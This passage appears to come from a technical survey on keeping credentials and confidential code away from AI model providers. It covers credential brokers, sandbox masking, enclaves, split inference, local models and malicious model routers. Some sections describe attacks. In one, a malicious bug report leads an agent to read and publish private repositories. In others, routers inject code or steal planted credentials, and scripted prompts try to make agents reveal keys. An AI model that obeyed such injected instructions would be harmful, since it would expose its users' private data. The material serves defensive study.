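6. GitHub returns the list, the broker passes it back, and the harness adds it to the transcript.

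The provider receives the command and the list of bugs but not the token. An attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get the token either. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for a group of healthcare agents, points out that such an attacker gains only the broker's interface. The attacker can still send requests through it while controlling the agent.

Brokers differ in how much of a request they check. Infisical, a company that sells software for managing secrets, describes in *Agent Proxy* a broker that uses the host name to decide which credential to add. By default, the broker forwards requests unchanged to hosts with no matching credential, so the agent can still install packages and read documentation. The agent could also upload a stolen file to one of these hosts unless the developer blocks them.

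*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which the broker gives the agent a temporary handle for one kind of request, such as sending data in a fixed format to one path on one host. Like Hardy's capabilities, the handle permits much less than the credential does. Before using the credential, the broker checks that the request fits the handle, that the handle belongs to the current session and hasn't expired, and that the request isn't a replay of an earlier one.

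### Secrets injected at run time

A simpler remedy is to delete the .env file and keep its contents in a secret store. When a program starts, a launcher fetches the secrets and puts them in that program's environment variables, where they stay until it exits. Infisical's *Your AI Coding Agent Is Reading Your .env File* recommends this approach and claims it removes "the agent's access path entirely".

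Supplying secrets through a launcher removes only the secrets file. The read tool has nothing to open, and nobody can commit the file by accident, but the program still holds the real password. If a failing test prints its settings, the password still enters the transcript. The agent may also be able to use the launcher with the developer's authority, and any program it starts that way receives the secrets. If the developer starts the agent itself through the launcher, every command the agent runs inherits them.

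The four keys that OpenCode printed in Dhuri's experiment were in environment variables. Chen and colleagues also cite printed output as their reason for classifying 80.5 percent of the vulnerable skills they found as information exposure. Infisical's documentation for its broker warns that anything in the agent's environment can end up in the context window and then in the provider's logs, which contradicts the claim in Infisical's blog post.

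### Sixteen probes of one vault

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic and tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. The vault gives the agent's code a list of connectors, one for each service, instead of the keys. The researchers ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. They set the expected result of each probe beforehand:

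| What the probes checked | Probes | As expected |
|---|---|---|
| The vault adds the credential only for the configured host | 5 | 5 |
| No credential in the process's environment | 2 | 2 |
| No credential in the usual file locations | 2 | 2 |
| No credential sent to other sites | 2 | 2 |
| The calling code can't see the credential | 2 | 2 |
| No access to the cloud host's own login credentials | 2 | 2 |
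| An authorized request works | 1 | 1 |

The GitHub experiment is more convincing. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code supplied no token, so the vault must have added one. Test sites that repeat back what they receive showed no token, and a request to OpenAI failed because it had no authentication.

In the FRED experiment, the authenticated request failed because the connector was set to put the key in a request header, but FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. No key leaked, but the connector was useless until somebody corrected it. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, which is why the table has no failures. The experiment also never confirmed that the vault was adding a key to any request. Its checks of other sites would have passed even if the vault had added none.

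A perfect score on 16 probes doesn't establish a failure rate. If the researchers had drawn 16 requests at random from everything agents do, zero leaks would still have been compatible with a leak rate of up to 17 percent (the 95 percent upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). But they chose the probes, so that limit doesn't apply. No probe involved a redirect, a reply telling a program to repeat its request at another address. A broker that always sent the credential to the new address too would have passed all 16 probes.

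Kenney and colleagues also say they didn't test OAuth refresh, in which a service issues a new token, or an attack on a configured service. Their search for credentials relied on common formats and variable names, so it could have missed an unfamiliar key. Storing a canary in the vault and searching for its exact text would avoid that problem. They suggest testing the vault with an established benchmark of attacks on agents, which would show much more than further probes of the same kind.

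### Scripted attacks on CapSeal

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups in which the agent held the credential directly. Scripts with fixed prompts tried to make each system reveal a key or use it for something forbidden, over both HTTP, the protocol of web requests, and SSH:

| Outcome | Two direct set-ups | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key appeared in output the agent could see | 100% | 0% |
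| SSH key appeared in output the agent could see | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden web request succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden SSH action succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The measure in the top row is close to provider exposure, because output the agent can see normally goes into the transcript. CapSeal did better only in that row. The forbidden actions failed in the direct set-ups too, so the test gives no evidence that CapSeal's detailed limits on paths and formats prevented anything.

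Jin and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 3.7 percent for outcomes that never occurred, which corresponds to about 100 runs. Such an interval applies to runs that vary as real sessions do. Repeating a fixed script 100 times is closer to checking the same case 100 times, so the rate against a determined attacker could be well above 3.7 percent.

In tests with services on the same machine, CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, delays a developer wouldn't notice.

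### Masking in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox includes a small credential broker. When a developer marks an environment variable as masked, commands in the sandbox receive a placeholder that lasts for one session. The sandbox's network proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to permitted hosts. Anthropic says neither the command nor its logs hold the real credential, so a failing test that prints the variable would send only the placeholder to the model provider.

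The proxy must decrypt web traffic to replace the placeholder with the real value, which requires a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental. Without that setting, the placeholder goes to the service unchanged and the login fails, but the secret isn't exposed. The developer can also list which hosts may receive each masked credential. If the developer omits that list, the proxy inserts the real value into any request that contains the placeholder, for any host the sandbox may contact.

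When a file is masked, commands on Linux read a copy with a placeholder in it. On macOS, they can't read the file at all, so tools that need it to log in stop working. A developer can give a pattern that picks out the secret within a file. If the pattern matches nothing, the default on Linux is to skip the masking, so commands can read the real file. A stricter option blocks the file instead.

Masking, like the rest of the sandbox, doesn't cover the built-in read tool, hooks or local tool servers, which can still access the real values. A read rule would stop the read tool, but it also applies inside the sandbox, so the developer should check that the masked copy remains readable.

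Database passwords are a bigger problem, because most database drivers don't use the proxy and can't connect from inside the sandbox. If a command needs the database, Anthropic suggests running it outside the sandbox, where it gets the real password. Masking therefore does little to protect a database password in a developer's .env file. Anthropic's secure deployment guide describes an alternative, a custom tool that passes the agent's request to a service outside the agent's environment. That service can log in to the database and return only the results.

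### Docker's sandboxes

Docker runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and keeps the broker outside it. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a proxy on the developer's computer recognizes requests to a known service and adds the credential to the request header. The agent sees only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed".

For credentials that don't fit this scheme, Docker has an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request to a chosen host. This is more flexible but riskier. If the agent posted a comment containing the placeholder to that host, the proxy would presumably replace it with the real credential, which would be published in the comment and which the agent could then read back into the transcript. Writing the credential only into the login header avoids this.

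SSH works without a placeholder because programs in the sandbox can have the developer's computer sign a login with an SSH key, but can't read or copy the key. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement for CapSeal because it is hard to limit what the agent does with the signatures. Their broker instead runs a restricted set of remote commands itself.

Khan (2026), in *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had*, tested Docker's sandbox on a real task, in which an agent repaired a faulty deployment in under five minutes and made dozens of authenticated calls to Anthropic. Khan then searched the agent's environment for words such as "token" and "password" and found nothing. His six other checks found no access to the rest of his computer. Like Kenney's probes, these checks were few and hand-picked.

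The key in Khan's test was also for Anthropic's own service. Anthropic had issued the key and received it with every call, so hiding it from the agent protected it from theft but did not keep it from the provider. A broker can keep a credential from the provider only when it is for another service, such as GitHub.

Some configurations put a real credential in the sandbox. Docker lets developers turn off login token masking, and a third-party agent that logs in from inside the sandbox stores its real token there. The project folder is also visible inside the sandbox, including any .env file in it. Docker tells users of its hosted agents not to put keys in prompts or in files inside the sandbox.

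Docker Agent, a separate product for building and running agents, mainly uses run-time injection. According to Docker's *Managing Secrets*, it takes credentials from sources such as environment variables, mounted files or the 1Password password manager, and gives tool servers the real values they need. By default, it also redacts recognized secrets from tool output before the next model call, though its patterns may miss some.

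The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the agent's commands can read | How the credential could still reach the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time injection | the real value | a program prints it |
| Claude Code, masked variable | a placeholder | a hook, tool server or unsandboxed command prints it |
| Claude Code, masked file | a placeholder on Linux, nothing on macOS | the built-in read tool opens the file |
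| Docker sandbox, stored secret | a stand-in | the project folder contains another copy |
| Docker sandbox, SSH key | signatures but not the key | the project folder contains another copy |
| Docker Agent, tool-server token | often the real value, if it came from an environment variable | a tool prints it and redaction misses it |

### What a broker leaves exposed

A broker doesn't reduce what a credential permits. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious bug report led an agent to read private GitHub repositories and publish their contents. One token covered every repository the user could reach. A broker that checked only the host name would have added the token to all those requests, because they went to GitHub. The private code would also have entered the transcript as the agent read it.

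Kenney and colleagues scored risks before and after adding their vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with excessive permissions, also 20 at first, fell only to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, though the direction of the changes is hard to dispute.

The service's reply can also contain secrets. An error message may quote the rejected key, and a request for a build system's settings may return the passwords stored there. CapSeal removes credentials from replies, but that wouldn't cover a customer's medical record, which the agent may have requested for a good reason. Only a narrower request or a filter on the reply would keep the record from the provider.

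Brokers also concentrate credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 disclosure by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets stored on its platform. Infisical recommends running its broker on a separate machine inside a private network. The agent's login to the broker doesn't grant access to secret values, so stealing that login doesn't reveal them.

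Credential brokers don't help with confidential files that the agent must edit, because the model needs the files' contents, not just the result of using them. Roy's build service has the same limitation.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Defenders of brokers can reply that credentials can be narrow and short-lived. If the GitHub token in Ganesan's example had covered only the public repository, the agent couldn't have read the private ones. A short-lived token also soon becomes useless to anyone who finds it in a provider's logs. If a credential leaks at a random moment in its life, a 90-day key stays valid for another 45 days on average, and a 15-minute token for another seven and a half minutes. Docker Desktop already issues 15-minute tokens for its model gateway, and Infisical can generate temporary credentials for databases and cloud services.

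Expiry doesn't prevent a token from being exposed, and it helps less when the theft is automated. Ganesan describes a worm that stole developers' tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Such a worm might need only a few minutes to do this. Binding the token to a private key that never leaves the developer's hardware would help more, because a copied token wouldn't work without that key.

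Ganesan's design combines such keys with a signed statement from a human that specifies which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, and when the permission ends. Riskier actions need a new approval. He hasn't built a full implementation, so there are no results yet.

Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source tool servers in which 53 percent relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens and only 8.5 percent used OAuth, the standard way to issue limited, expiring tokens. When a service offers only a fixed key, a broker at least makes the key easier to replace. Infisical's broker starts using a new key within about a minute of the owner changing it, and the agent doesn't have to be restarted.

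## What providers promise, and what confidential or local inference can guarantee

A credential broker can keep a GitHub token from the model provider, but not the confidential code that an agent has to edit. The owner of that code can rely on the provider's promises, use technology that stops the provider from reading the code, or run the model without a provider. A contract shows what the provider has agreed to do, but only technical evidence can show whether it could read the code.

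### What the contracts cover

The main questions for a contract are how long the provider keeps transcripts, whether it trains models on them, when its staff may read them, and whether a customer can have nothing stored. The answers often depend on the type of account.

In August 2025, Anthropic asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train models on their chats and Claude Code sessions. It said it would keep data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they refused. The change did not apply to business plans or the API, where Anthropic did not train on customers' data without permission.

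OpenAI made a similar distinction that year. It could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but by default it did not train on data from business plans or its API. It kept API data for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, and eligible customers could apply for zero retention. Both companies let staff review some conversations when investigating abuse and made exceptions for legal obligations.

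These are 2025 terms and may have changed, so a developer should check the current contract for the account the agent uses. An employee who logs in with a personal subscription may put the employer's code under consumer terms, even if the employer has a business contract with the same provider.

Zero retention means the provider doesn't store the prompt or the reply after processing them, but the provider still receives the whole transcript. The promise doesn't cover the session file on the developer's disk or the logs of a gateway between the developer and the provider.

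### When a promise is enough

A contract is probably enough for many developers. Companies already keep source code on GitHub and email with Microsoft or Google under similar promises. A provider that secretly trained on business customers' code would risk being sued and losing those customers. If the secret is a password, the provider only has to honor the contract until the owner changes the password.

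Customers can't check most of what providers promise. They can't search the provider's servers for leftover copies or see which employees have opened a transcript. An outside auditor can examine the provider's procedures, but the customer then has to trust the auditor. A customer could plant a canary, a unique made-up string, in a prompt and see whether a later model repeats it. If the model did, that would be strong evidence that it was trained on the prompt. If it didn't, that would prove little, because models don't repeat most of the text they learn from.

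A court can also require a provider to keep data that it promised to delete. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API records that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation lasted until September. It didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI hadn't stored their records.

Agyemang and colleagues list insiders and subpoenas among the ways prompt logs could reach someone else. Short retention reduces both risks, which matter most for secrets the owner can't revoke, such as an unpublished algorithm.

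### Enclaves and attestation

Confidential computing protects text while the server processes it, which an encrypted connection doesn't do. The processor runs a program in an isolated area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment, whose memory the server's operating system and administrators can't read. A confidential virtual machine applies this protection to a whole virtual machine.

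Before sending anything, the user's software has to check that it is talking to a real enclave running the right program. This check is called remote attestation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe a version that works roughly like this:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code. Anyone can build it and calculate its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact program.
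2. The user's software sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement of the running program, the random number and the enclave's encryption key.
4. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.
5. If both are correct, the software encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement. Including the key in the statement stops the operator from substituting its own key and reading the prompt.

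Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that saved every prompt to an outside server could pass the same check, so somebody has to read the source code. The user also has to trust the hardware maker, its signing keys and the software that performs the check. Xie and colleagues cite attacks that broke enclaves through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing.

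Running a model inside an enclave doesn't make it less capable, because the model is the same. But customers can't add an enclave to a provider's servers, so they depend on the provider to offer one.

### Hiding the text from the GPUs

Giving each customer a separate enclave with its own copy of a large model would take too much memory. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Talaria that splits the work between a confidential virtual machine in the provider's data center and the provider's ordinary GPUs. The virtual machine holds the customer's text and performs the steps that don't need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The GPUs do the large multiplications by the weights, but they receive only masked numbers.

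Let *E* be the numbers that represent the text, *W* the weights and *M* a random mask. The virtual machine sends *E* + *M*, and the GPU returns

(*E* + *M*)*W* = *EW* + *MW*.

The virtual machine subtracts *MW* to get *EW*, the result the model needs. Neither the virtual machine, which lacks the weights *W*, nor the provider, which lacks the mask *M*, can calculate *MW* directly. Talaria therefore makes each mask by multiplying a fixed public base, *M*_pub, by secret random numbers, *M*_pvt. The GPU multiplies the base by the weights once, in advance, and the virtual machine uses that result to calculate *MW* for each new mask.

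Here is a small example:

- The text is (3, 5) and the weights are (4, 1), so the correct result is 3×4 + 5×1 = 17.
- The public base is (1, 2). The GPU has already calculated 1×4 + 2×1 = 6.
- The virtual machine picks the secret number 7, which makes the mask (7, 14), and sends (10, 19).
- The GPU returns 10×4 + 19×1 = 59.
- The virtual machine subtracts 7×6 = 42 and gets 17.

Huang and colleagues tested how much text an existing attack program could recover from the numbers that reached the GPU. They compared Talaria with Cape, which replaces some words in the prompt, and SPD, an earlier enclave design that protects the prompt but not the response. These are averages over four sets of text:

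| Protection | Prompt tokens recovered | Response tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Cape | about 85% | about 85% |
| SPD | not reported | 97.5% |
| Talaria | 1.3% | 1.3% |

With the same random settings, the model's answers were identical with and without Talaria.

The slowdown is less clear because the paper shows delays only in charts and gives no overall figure. Talaria was faster than SPD and than giving each customer a full copy of the model. But none of the three enclave designs can process several customers' prompts together, as an ordinary server does, so the first token takes longer to arrive. The speed tests used replies of 100 tokens and prompts of at most 256, while a coding agent's requests are much longer.

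Talaria assumes an honest-but-curious provider, not one that breaks the protocol. Huang and colleagues also exclude side channels, physical attacks and compromised supply chains.

The mask also has a weakness, at least as the paper describes it. In the example, the provider knows that the mask is a multiple of (1, 2), so it can cancel the mask by doubling the first number it receives and subtracting the second. This gives 2×10 − 19 = 1, the same result as for the real text, 2×3 − 5 = 1. The provider has therefore learned an exact fact about the text.

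This works in general. For any list of numbers *v* with *M*_pub *v* = 0,

(*E* + *M*)*v* = *Ev*.

Such lists always exist if the base has fewer rows than columns, which Talaria requires to keep the weights secret. Huang and colleagues warn that a mask with this limitation would let the provider recover information exactly. Their privacy proof assumes a mask without the limitation, but their formula can't produce one.

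The evaluation of Talaria used three attacks, all from earlier work on other systems. The 1.3 percent figure therefore doesn't limit what a provider could recover with an attack designed for Talaria. Talaria would also need a different mask for its privacy proof to apply.

### Splitting the model

Split inference doesn't need an enclave. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. In *NOIR*, the customer runs the first block of layers and the last four blocks, and the provider runs the blocks between them. The provider receives and returns only embeddings, so it never handles readable text.

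But embeddings can reveal the text they came from. When the researchers left them unprotected, a reconstruction attack recovered the gist of 99 percent of the generated programs. In about 46 percent of cases, the reconstructed program passed at least one of the tests that the original passed.

The researchers therefore added two defenses. The customer randomly alters the embedding of each token in the vocabulary once and secretly shuffles the numbering of the tokens, then retrains its own layers to work with these changes. With both defenses, the attack didn't recover the gist of any program. However, 3.8 percent of the reconstructions still contained a real package, variable or function name, down from 98 percent, which matters if the names themselves are confidential.

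A parameter called *ε* controls how much the customer alters the embeddings. For any two tokens *t* and *t*′ and any possible altered embedding *O*, the method *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*t*) = *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*t*′) = *O*].

A small *ε* makes tokens hard to tell apart, but it also makes the model less accurate. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, one 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.3 percent on the first attempt with *ε* = 13 and 65.9 percent with *ε* = 27. On a harder benchmark, it solved 31.1 percent with *ε* = 27, compared with 31.7 percent for the original model.

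The guarantee depends on how long the secret is. For a prompt of 200 tokens and *ε* = 13, the researchers calculate that the chance of recovering the gist is below 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. But with a vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, their formula allows up to about a 75 percent chance of recovering any single token. For a secret of five tokens, the limit is that chance to the fifth power, or about 23 percent. With *ε* = 27, the limit for each token is almost 100 percent, so the formula gives no useful guarantee. The real risk may be much lower than these upper limits, but at *ε* = 27 the only evidence for privacy is that the tested attacks failed.

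Better attacks may be possible. In a pilot study, the researchers compared the positions of embeddings across many prompts and recovered a few words from the fixed instructions, such as "Python" and "function". Adding up to eight random characters at the start of each prompt prevented this, but adding 20 noticeably worsened the model's output. A coding agent might be easier to attack this way because it sends the same long instructions with every request. The researchers also warn that a provider could train its own layers to cancel out the alterations.

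The system generated 21.49 tokens per second, compared with 22.96 for the same model on one server. But both halves were in the same cloud region. Each new token requires a round trip between customer and provider, so a 50-millisecond round trip would reduce the speed to about 10 tokens per second. The customer also needs a powerful GPU to retrain its layers. The researchers estimate that renting one would cost $152 to $2,394, depending on the amount of training data.

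The customer needs a copy of the outer layers, so the method suits open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't use it with Claude Code or Codex running their usual models.

### Computing on text the server can't read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt. The customer doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or staff, but Agyemang and colleagues put the slowdown at 10,000 to 100,000 times for models with more than 100 million parameters. At that rate, a reply that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 28 hours and 12 days.

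Multi-party computation splits the input into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. The servers calculate the answer together without any of them seeing the input, but they could recover it by combining their shares. Agyemang and colleagues put the slowdown at 100 to 1,000 times, so the 10-second reply would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours.

These figures come from the paper's review of earlier work, not from its own tests. Its tests of homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation did not run a complete language model. The homomorphic encryption test ran only a small program that sorts text into sensitive and not sensitive. The multi-party computation test ran only a model's initial token lookup, which leaves the later layers unprotected. Both tests used at most 20 samples of each kind of text and simulated the computing time. The paper's results table lists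 zero leakage for both methods, but this follows from how the methods are supposed to work.

### Models on the developer's own machine

If the developer configures the harness to use a model running on their own computer, the transcript doesn't have to leave that computer, and no model provider receives it. Web searches, remote tool servers and usage reports from the harness may still send data out. A local model also doesn't stop a malicious build script from stealing a key.

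The main drawback of local inference is capability. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading proprietary ones and are too large for an ordinary laptop, which can run only smaller, weaker models. In *LLM-Redactor*, for example, most of the code requests were too hard for the local 3-billion-parameter model. A company can run a larger model on its own servers, though *NOIR* describes this as too expensive for most companies. Renting access to an open-weight model is cheaper, but the hosting company then becomes the provider.

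Local software can also keep prompts for longer than users expect. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, planted unique markers in prompts and then searched the computer for them. After 12 simulated users had taken turns on one server, the researchers found 110 copies of prompts from 11 of them in its memory. Ordinary steps such as formatting the request had created most of the copies, and the software hadn't erased them. A patch that cleared some of these copies reduced the total to 78, but prompts from 11 users remained. Once the server program stopped, the researchers found no copies in the memory they examined.

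LM Studio, a popular program for running local models, saved prompts to a plain-text log on disk by default in the version the researchers tested, and they could still read those prompts days later. After they turned off the logSensitiveData setting, they found no new copies. They found no copies on disk for Ollama, a similar program. They also saw no attempts to send prompts over the network in 205 Ollama sessions or in their test of LM Studio.

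An attacker can read these leftovers only by running a program under the developer's account. Such a program could usually open .env directly, so the leftovers matter most when the secret is no longer in a file or when the developer typed it into the chat.

Sharing a local server creates more serious problems. Many local tools run models with llama.cpp, which has an optional feature for saving conversations. With that feature on, one user could load another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials, and the model then repeated the other user's secret in 126 of them. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the server answers faster when it has recently processed the same opening text. With one model, the first token arrived after 20 milliseconds instead of 786, so a user could test guesses about how somebody else's prompt began.

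A count on July 4, 2026 found 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. A developer who runs Ollama should therefore check that it accepts connections only from the same machine.

### Routers between the agent and the provider

A model router offers many providers' models through one address and one account. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a new connection to the provider, so the router can read the whole transcript and alter the reply. A customer's zero-retention agreement with the provider does not bind the router.

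Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify stores, and 400 free ones from public communities. They sent planted credentials through the routers and watched what happened:

| Behavior | Routers (of 428) |
|---|---|
| Added malicious code to replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used triggers designed to avoid detection | 2 |
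| Accessed Amazon accounts with the planted credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted private key | 1 |

The 17 routers are 4 percent of the sample. More routers could have collected credentials, because the researchers could detect the theft of a planted credential only when somebody used it. But they sampled routers from cheap and free markets, so the rate probably doesn't apply to large commercial gateways or to gateways that companies run themselves.

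A router can also expose secrets through poor security. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers, and the traffic through them included 440 Codex sessions and exposed 99 credentials, or about one for every 4.4 sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without approval prompts. The credential count is one of the few taken from agent traffic instead of published files. The rate isn't typical, because people who send their work through an insecure router are probably less careful than most.

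Running one's own gateway doesn't remove every risk. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a common gateway program, that appeared on Python's public package registry in March 2026 and collected users' credentials.

### Sealing a router in an enclave

A developer who doesn't need a router can connect directly to the provider. For those who need one, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS in June 2026. Only the router code that handles the text runs inside an enclave. A small program on the developer's machine checks the enclave's attestation before sending the request. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave, where the operator can manage them without seeing the text. The code in the enclave has a fixed list of destinations, so the operator can't redirect a transcript to its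 own server.

The trusted program is only 851 lines long, so it is practical to review. To test this, the researchers planted ten security faults in a small test version, and Claude Code found all ten while Codex found eight. In the researchers' own tests, AEGIS blocked code injection and credential theft that succeeded against an ordinary router.

It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 milliseconds for the enclave and its checks. For a 1-megabyte request, the delay was 52 milliseconds. All 300 test requests to three real providers succeeded.

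AEGIS doesn't hide the size or timing of messages. Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed streamed replies from this information alone, and a router's operator is well placed to do the same. AEGIS also assumes that the provider is honest. The enclave decrypts each transcript and sends it on in a form the provider can read, so AEGIS can stop a router from stealing a password but can't keep it from the provider.

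The operator can also still choose among the approved providers, which matters if a company has a zero-retention agreement with one provider but not with another. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, let the customer attach rules to each request, such as requiring the router to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. An enclave enforces the rules and signs a record of which provider answered. Their prototype completed 30 live requests, and in separate software tests the added delay was 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The customer can use the record to verify where the transcript went, but must rely on the contract for what the provider did with it.
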